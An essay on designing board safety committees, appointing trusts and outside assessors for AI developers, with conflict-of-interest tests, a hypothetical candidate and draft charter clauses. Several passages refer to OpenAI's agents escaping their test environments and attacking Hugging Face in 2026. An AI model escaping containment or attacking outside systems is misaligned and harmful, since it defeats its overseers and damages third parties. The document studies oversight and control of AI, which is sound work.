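Stock exchanges wrote their rules for audit committee membership for companies that can choose from thousands of qualified outsiders, publish regular accounts and have shareholders who lose money when directors fail. A safety committee at an AI developer works under different conditions, so copying those rules would exclude some of the people it needs and allow some serious conflicts of interest.

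### Where the ordinary rules break down

An audit committee can require members to have expertise and no ties to the company because many retired accountants meet both requirements. Far fewer people understand frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Many of these experts have worked for a developer or take grants from one, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many also hold shares in one. A strict bar on ties could therefore leave a committee unable to understand the evidence, but requiring only disclosure would admit people who stand to lose money if they block a release.

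For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that vary by role. The lead auditor should not directly hold shares in the developer, while other team members should disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many candidates, a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task under another lead. A board committee could similarly reserve votes for members without ties and let specialists with ties advise them. The danger is that the lead may approve the specialist's work without exercising independent judgment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

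Former employees can cut their financial ties to a company by selling their shares, but not at short notice if the company is private. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier for its former staff. Former OpenAI staff may have to wait for a public offering, which the company was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain.

Speed is another difficulty, because ordinary board committees meet on a fixed schedule. Axon's ethics board held two official meetings a year. At OpenAI in July 2026, three days passed between the server crash and the restart of the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can't respond to an emergency unless it can call its own meetings at short notice. Requiring many members to take part in a vote (a high quorum) can also bias a board towards inaction.

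One solution is to make stopping easier than approving. Suppose a committee has five members and each has a 60% chance of being free on a given day, independently of the others. At least three will be free 68% of the time, and at least one will be free 99% of the time. A rule could therefore let any single member order a short pause but require three votes to approve a release, which would be delayed if too few members were free.

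An audit committee can check managers' claims against bank records and published accounting standards. A safety committee can't easily check claims about an unreleased model, because the evidence is secret and the developer's own staff hold nearly all of it. A right to receive the board's papers therefore gives the committee little protection against misleading reports. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and think whistleblowers' reports may be too negative, so they advise boards to cross-check several sources. Part-time members would need staff to do this for them because it takes time.

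Brundage and colleagues suggest more ways to detect omissions. Auditors could inspect a random sample of records, or use "compute accounting", which tracks a developer's computing power to reveal large undisclosed training runs. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

Shareholder elections are a poor check where founders control the votes. The founders can remove a director for being too weak or too strict, and an independent nominating committee can't help if they can defeat its candidates. Another body would have to appoint and remove the safety overseers. It would also need a veto over changes to this arrangement, because otherwise the founders could repeal it when it constrained them.

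Finally, the usual rules assume that the people who elect directors bear most of the loss when directors choose badly. Companies often pay directors partly in shares for this reason, but on a safety committee such pay creates a conflict of interest. A member with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a delay lowers the price by 10%, while an accident may mostly harm people outside the company. Cash pay removes the incentive to avoid delays but doesn't give the member a reason to protect those people, so her role definition should also put their safety first, and somebody outside the company should be able to ask her to explain her decisions.

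### Existing proposals and surveys

Most proposals for these bodies rest on their authors' judgement and on comparisons with other industries. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate formation committee choose an ethics board's first members, because a bad first choice can destroy the board, as it did at Google. They also recommend that the board then fill its own vacancies, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and should never be a response to the member's decisions. The company should fund the board indirectly and several years in advance.

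The study of national constitutions gives the removal rule some support. The advice on vacancies has much less support, and following it would leave nobody able to correct a board that chooses its successors badly. Schuett and colleagues recognize that a powerful ethics board would itself need oversight, and suggest a central body to oversee several boards. Their evidence is the published experience of a handful of boards, and they say that it is very difficult to make recommendations in the abstract.

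They also suggest that a board's best ally inside the company may be internal audit, a team that checks how the company manages risk. Schuett argued in a separate 2023 paper that developers aiming at artificial general intelligence need such a team, and that it should report to the board instead of management. He acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he expected. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to reassure outsiders. Both views can be right, since the team may keep directors well informed without convincing the public.

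In another 2023 paper, Schuett and others surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model and should let third parties audit it. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates OpenAI's SSC and the agreements with embedded assessors. It recorded opinions, and some respondents worked for the companies concerned. Agreeing that third parties should audit models also doesn't imply a view on who should choose the auditors.

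Surveys of the companies have a different weakness because the companies write the answers themselves. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the outside groups that had tested its o3 model and wrote that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". OpenAI did not explain in its answer who decides what is relevant.

The companies' published safety policies are a better check, although they cover only what the companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of 12 developers. It gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90% for oversight by a board risk committee. Anthropic got 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated committee. It now has one. The other nine scored 10% or less. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion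 over whether to go ahead. OpenAI's high grade came only months before its agents began escaping from their test environments, so a good policy may be weak evidence that the committee is well informed.

Of these proposals, *Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed on independence. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods in both directions and avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Even a firm with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

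The paper also grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they can give. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI. Membership rules can't provide that confidence, because an honest, expert assessor with no ties to a developer could still miss a training run that the developer hid.

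Nearly 50 people wrote the paper, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. Some work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if developers adopted the proposals. The paper's case for independence draws mainly on finance and other regulated industries. Those examples are reasonable evidence for a rule against paying auditors according to their findings, but they can't show how many years an AI researcher should wait before auditing a former employer.

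### What should come first

One argument for putting independence first is that a committee can hire expertise but not loyalty. Honest lay members who don't understand a test result can ask an evaluator to explain it, but experts who want the release to go ahead have no reason to ask. Evidence from the uninformed watchdogs in Gillette and colleagues' laboratory experiments on boards and from the reassigned auditors in Gujarat supports this view.

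The experimenters could guarantee that outsiders were loyal, but no real company can, and the American reforms seem to have hurt companies that outsiders found hard to understand. The evidence for independence is strongest on who chooses, pays and removes the overseer. It is weaker for the lists of forbidden ties that make up most written tests of independence, because the lists miss friendships and other social ties.

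One reason to require expertise is that board members who can't interpret the evidence depend on whoever presents it, whatever that person's motives. Hiring an adviser only partly solves this, because members must still know enough to choose a good one and notice when the adviser is wrong. German banks whose boards knew more about finance lost less in the financial crisis.

However, American banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the same crisis, and expertise alone was not significantly linked to misconduct in company accounts. OpenAI's SSC already had the relevant experts when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Expertise seems to help when the expert has the standing to contradict managers and a duty to people other than shareholders. A safety committee therefore needs some experts, but a rule requiring every member to be one could produce a committee that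 shares the developer's outlook.

Advocates of public representation can reply that much of the disagreement about AI is not technical. Two scientists may agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk. Scientists have no special authority on that question, and the people who would bear the risk have a strong claim to a say in it. Schuett and colleagues also think a more diverse board is more likely to notice unfamiliar risks.

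Lay members have a discouraging record. They took a smaller part in reviews on medical research boards, and the German state banks that had them on their boards suffered heavy losses. Neither example is a fair test of public representatives with staff, time and real votes. Public members might be more useful helping to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows which model it will hold back. A specialist could then judge whether a particular model exceeds that level.

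The last position is that powers and information matter more than who the members are. Axon's well-qualified advisers had no power except to resign, and Boeing's directors never heard about the missing bolts. The watchdogs in the experiments succeeded because they could block a decision. Powers are also easier to write into rules than good character, and outsiders can more easily check whether a committee has a veto than whether its members are brave.

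However, a board's powers matter only if its members are willing to use them. A chief executive who chooses compliant members can give them a veto with little risk that they will use it, and their approval may then make a dangerous release look respectable. Members who do use their powers may still fail. OpenAI's directors had more power than almost any other body of this kind when they removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within a week.

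The best first step is usually to improve whichever factor is weakest, so no single order of priorities suits every developer. An overseer like those in the earlier worked example, with 0.2 for access to information and 0.8 each for recognition and willingness to object, has a 13% chance of stopping a hazard. Raising her willingness to 1 increases this to 16%, while raising her access by the same amount, to 0.4, doubles it to 26%.

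At OpenAI, the main weakness is probably the Safety and Security Committee's information and staff, since the committee already has experts and can halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members from outside the company's management but no AI specialist, so it seems to lack expertise more than independence. At a developer whose chief executive can replace the whole board, independent appointment should probably come first, because any other improvement could otherwise be temporary.

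### A hypothetical candidate

Two hypothetical developers, Lab A and Lab B, both want the same researcher on their board safety committees. She left a technical job at Lab A four years ago. She now runs a non-profit that spends $5 million a year, and $3 million of that is a personal gift from Lab B's founder. Her husband bought $400,000 of Lab A's shares with his own money and has never worked there.

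The table applies the New York Stock Exchange's fixed bars and two invented rules. The safety-committee test bars anyone who worked for the developer in the past five years, anyone whose household owns shares in a frontier developer, and anyone whose employer gets more than 10% of its income from the developer, its founders or its executives. The cooling-off rule makes an evaluator's staff wait two years before assessing a former employer. The column for this rule shows the result if an evaluator wanted to send her to the lab as an assessor.

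| Tie | Lab she would oversee | Stock exchange's fixed bars | Safety-committee test | Evaluator's cooling-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at Lab A, four years ago | Lab A | Passes, as the bar lasts three years | Fails, as the bar lasts five years | Passes, as the wait is two years |
| Husband's shares in Lab A | Lab A | Passes, as shares alone are no bar | Fails until he sells | Not covered |
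| Husband's shares in Lab A | Lab B | Passes | Fails until he sells | Not covered |
| Founder's gift to her non-profit | Lab B | Passes, as the company itself pays nothing | Fails, as the gift is 60% of the budget | Not covered |

The exchange's fixed bars would let her join either committee, the safety-committee test would keep her off both, and the cooling-off rule would let her assess either lab. Under the exchange's open standard, each board would still have to decide whether she has a material relationship with the company. Lab B's board could find that the gift counts as a material relationship, but the lab's founder may well have helped choose that board's members.

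Her old job is probably the least worrying of her ties. It ended some time ago, and she learned there which records to ask for. There is no good evidence that five years is a better limit than three, so a committee that needs her knowledge could reasonably grant a public waiver for the missing year.

The shares are a more direct conflict but an easy one to remove. If a delay at Lab A lowered the share price by 5%, the couple would lose $20,000. On Lab B's committee, she could have the opposite incentive, since a delay there might help Lab A. Her husband can solve both problems by selling the shares, assuming they trade publicly.

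The gift is much harder to deal with. Lab B's founder can stop giving if she votes to hold back the lab's model, and her non-profit would then lose most of its staff. She can't recuse herself either, because nearly all of the safety committee's decisions are about Lab B. She should not join the committee until the non-profit has found other donors.

A cooling-off rule would miss this because it covers only past jobs, so evaluators need other rules as well. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the evaluator to recusing anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation it is assessing, but does not mention spouses' shares or a cooling-off period. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. If the researcher's non-profit had had the same rule and Lab B's founder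 still worked at the lab, it could not have taken his money. METR does use a lot of free access to developers' models, but this is a weaker form of dependence because METR can't pay salaries with it.

The three tests in the table also give only a yes or a no. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has a more flexible system for its own grant-making staff. Employees list their ties at least once a year, and the funder's lawyers then recommend a remedy, ranging from telling the other people who approve the grant to bringing in an independent reviewer or recusing the employee. A similar system could let the researcher join Lab A's committee once they no longer hold the shares. It would work only if somebody other than Lab A's managers chose the remedy.

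### Clauses for a board safety committee

The clauses below are starting points for a developer's charter, and the numbers in them are matters of judgement.

> The company may not release a model, or run one internally with its safeguards switched off, until a majority of the committee approves in writing. Any member may stop such work for 72 hours.

Requiring board approval gives managers a reason to bring evidence forward. The requirement covers internal tests because the Hugging Face attack began in one. By contrast, a newer OpenAI safety policy, written to comply with Californian and European law, mostly covers models that the company deploys externally, according to Not For Private Gain. The rules would cause delays, even for harmless models, and a stubborn member could use her pauses to obstruct. Allowing each member only two pauses a year would limit such obstruction. Theory and laboratory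 experiments support the board's veto fairly well, but the single-member pause is untested.

> The committee has at least five members. None may work for the company, and no member's household may own its shares. At least two members must have trained advanced AI models or tested them for dangerous capabilities. Specialists with ties to the company may advise but not vote.

This clause is meant to bring in expertise without giving votes to people who profit from a release. Two experts can check each other, and the committee still has one if the other resigns. The developer would have to pay members well in cash, and some excellent candidates would refuse to sell their shares. Studies of drug advisers and bank boards moderately support limiting ties and requiring relevant skill. Klein's study of audit committees suggests that most of the benefit may come from an independent majority, so a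 developer that can't fill every seat with independent members could allow one or two voting members with ties.

> The appointing trust chooses each member for a single six-year term. It may remove a member only by a two-thirds vote and only for neglect, misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest, never for their decision about a model.

A member limited to one six-year term has nothing to gain by pleasing whoever would otherwise reappoint her. The company would lose good members after six years and have to keep mediocre ones until then. The evidence for this limit is better than for most clauses, since research on national constitutions and on directors' deaths both support it. However, both findings are correlations, and investors may care little about safety.

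The committee hires and dismisses its own full-time staff. They may read any record relevant to safety and speak to any employee without telling managers. The company sets aside their budget three years in advance.

Under its agreements with California and Delaware, OpenAI has to give its nonprofit the resources and staff reasonably required for the mission. "Reasonably" is hard to check, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish specific figures. Six staff at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is trivial for a large developer. The greater drawback is the risk of leaks, since the staff could read almost everything. The evidence for the clause comes from the American board studies and from several cases in which directors did not know what was happening. No study has compared safety committees with and without their own staff.

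### Clauses for an appointing trust

> Two of the five trustees come from a list drawn up by scientific and consumer organisations that take no money from AI developers. If any seat stays empty for 90 days, those organisations fill it.

Outside nominations give outsiders some influence over a body that would otherwise choose all its own successors, without letting them control it. They also offer a form of public representation that doesn't require a lay person to interpret test results. But the nominating organisations have their own interests and could choose someone with a fixed opinion about AI who is unwilling to consider evidence. The deadline might also rush the choice. Support for this clause is weak and comes mostly from theories of accountability.

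> The company may not abolish the trust or change its powers without the written consent of a named public authority.

This clause stops founders from rewriting the charter alone. The study of European regulators supports requiring a second party's consent, although it found only a correlation and covered public bodies. The clause would make mistakes slow to correct. It could also give a government influence over a private company, and a hostile official might refuse a sensible change or demand something in return for consent. Giving the power to consent to a court would be safer than giving it to a minister.

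> For each appointment, the trust publishes who proposed the candidate, what qualifies her, and her financial and personal ties to AI developers and their senior executives.

This clause would let a critic compare each member's record with the trust's stated reason for choosing her. Some good candidates would dislike the loss of privacy, and a trust might choose people whose careers look tidy on paper. The experiments on disclosure give reason not to rely on it alone. But disclosure is more useful here because the committee's members can't be removed for their decisions, so the public's best chance to object is when they are appointed.

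### Clauses for an outside assessor

The safety committee chooses the assessor and agrees on a fixed fee before work begins. Managers may object to a person only on security grounds, and the committee decides whether the objection is justified.

Managers who choose an assessor can favour a lenient one without asking her for a good report. This clause has the best support of any here because of the Gujarat trial, although the trial tested several changes at once and concerned pollution. A committee is also closer to the developer than the researchers were to the factories. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company they audit. Under this clause, the developer may have to admit an assessor it dislikes, and a committee without enough staff could choose poorly.

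The lead assessor may not own shares in any frontier developer. She must not have worked in the past two years for the developer she assesses, and she may not join it in the next two. Recent employees may carry out named technical tasks under her direction, and she signs the report.

The ban on joining the developer matters at least as much as the look-back period, because it addresses any hope the report's writer may have of working there later. However, small non-profits might struggle to recruit people who accept the ban. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which signatures improved financial audits. The length of the waiting periods is a guess.

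The committee receives the full report at the same time as managers. If the company refuses access, the assessor reports the claim as unverified. The report expires when the company makes a major change to the model or its safeguards.

Managers could otherwise soften a finding before the overseers read it, or win approval for a new version of a model using tests of an old one. Brundage and colleagues propose versions of all three provisions and compare the treatment of refused access to established auditing standards. There is no agreed definition yet of a major change to an AI model. A strict definition could require a new assessment every few weeks, while a loose one would let a developer rely on an outdated report. The clause has sound precedents in other industries but no track record in AI.
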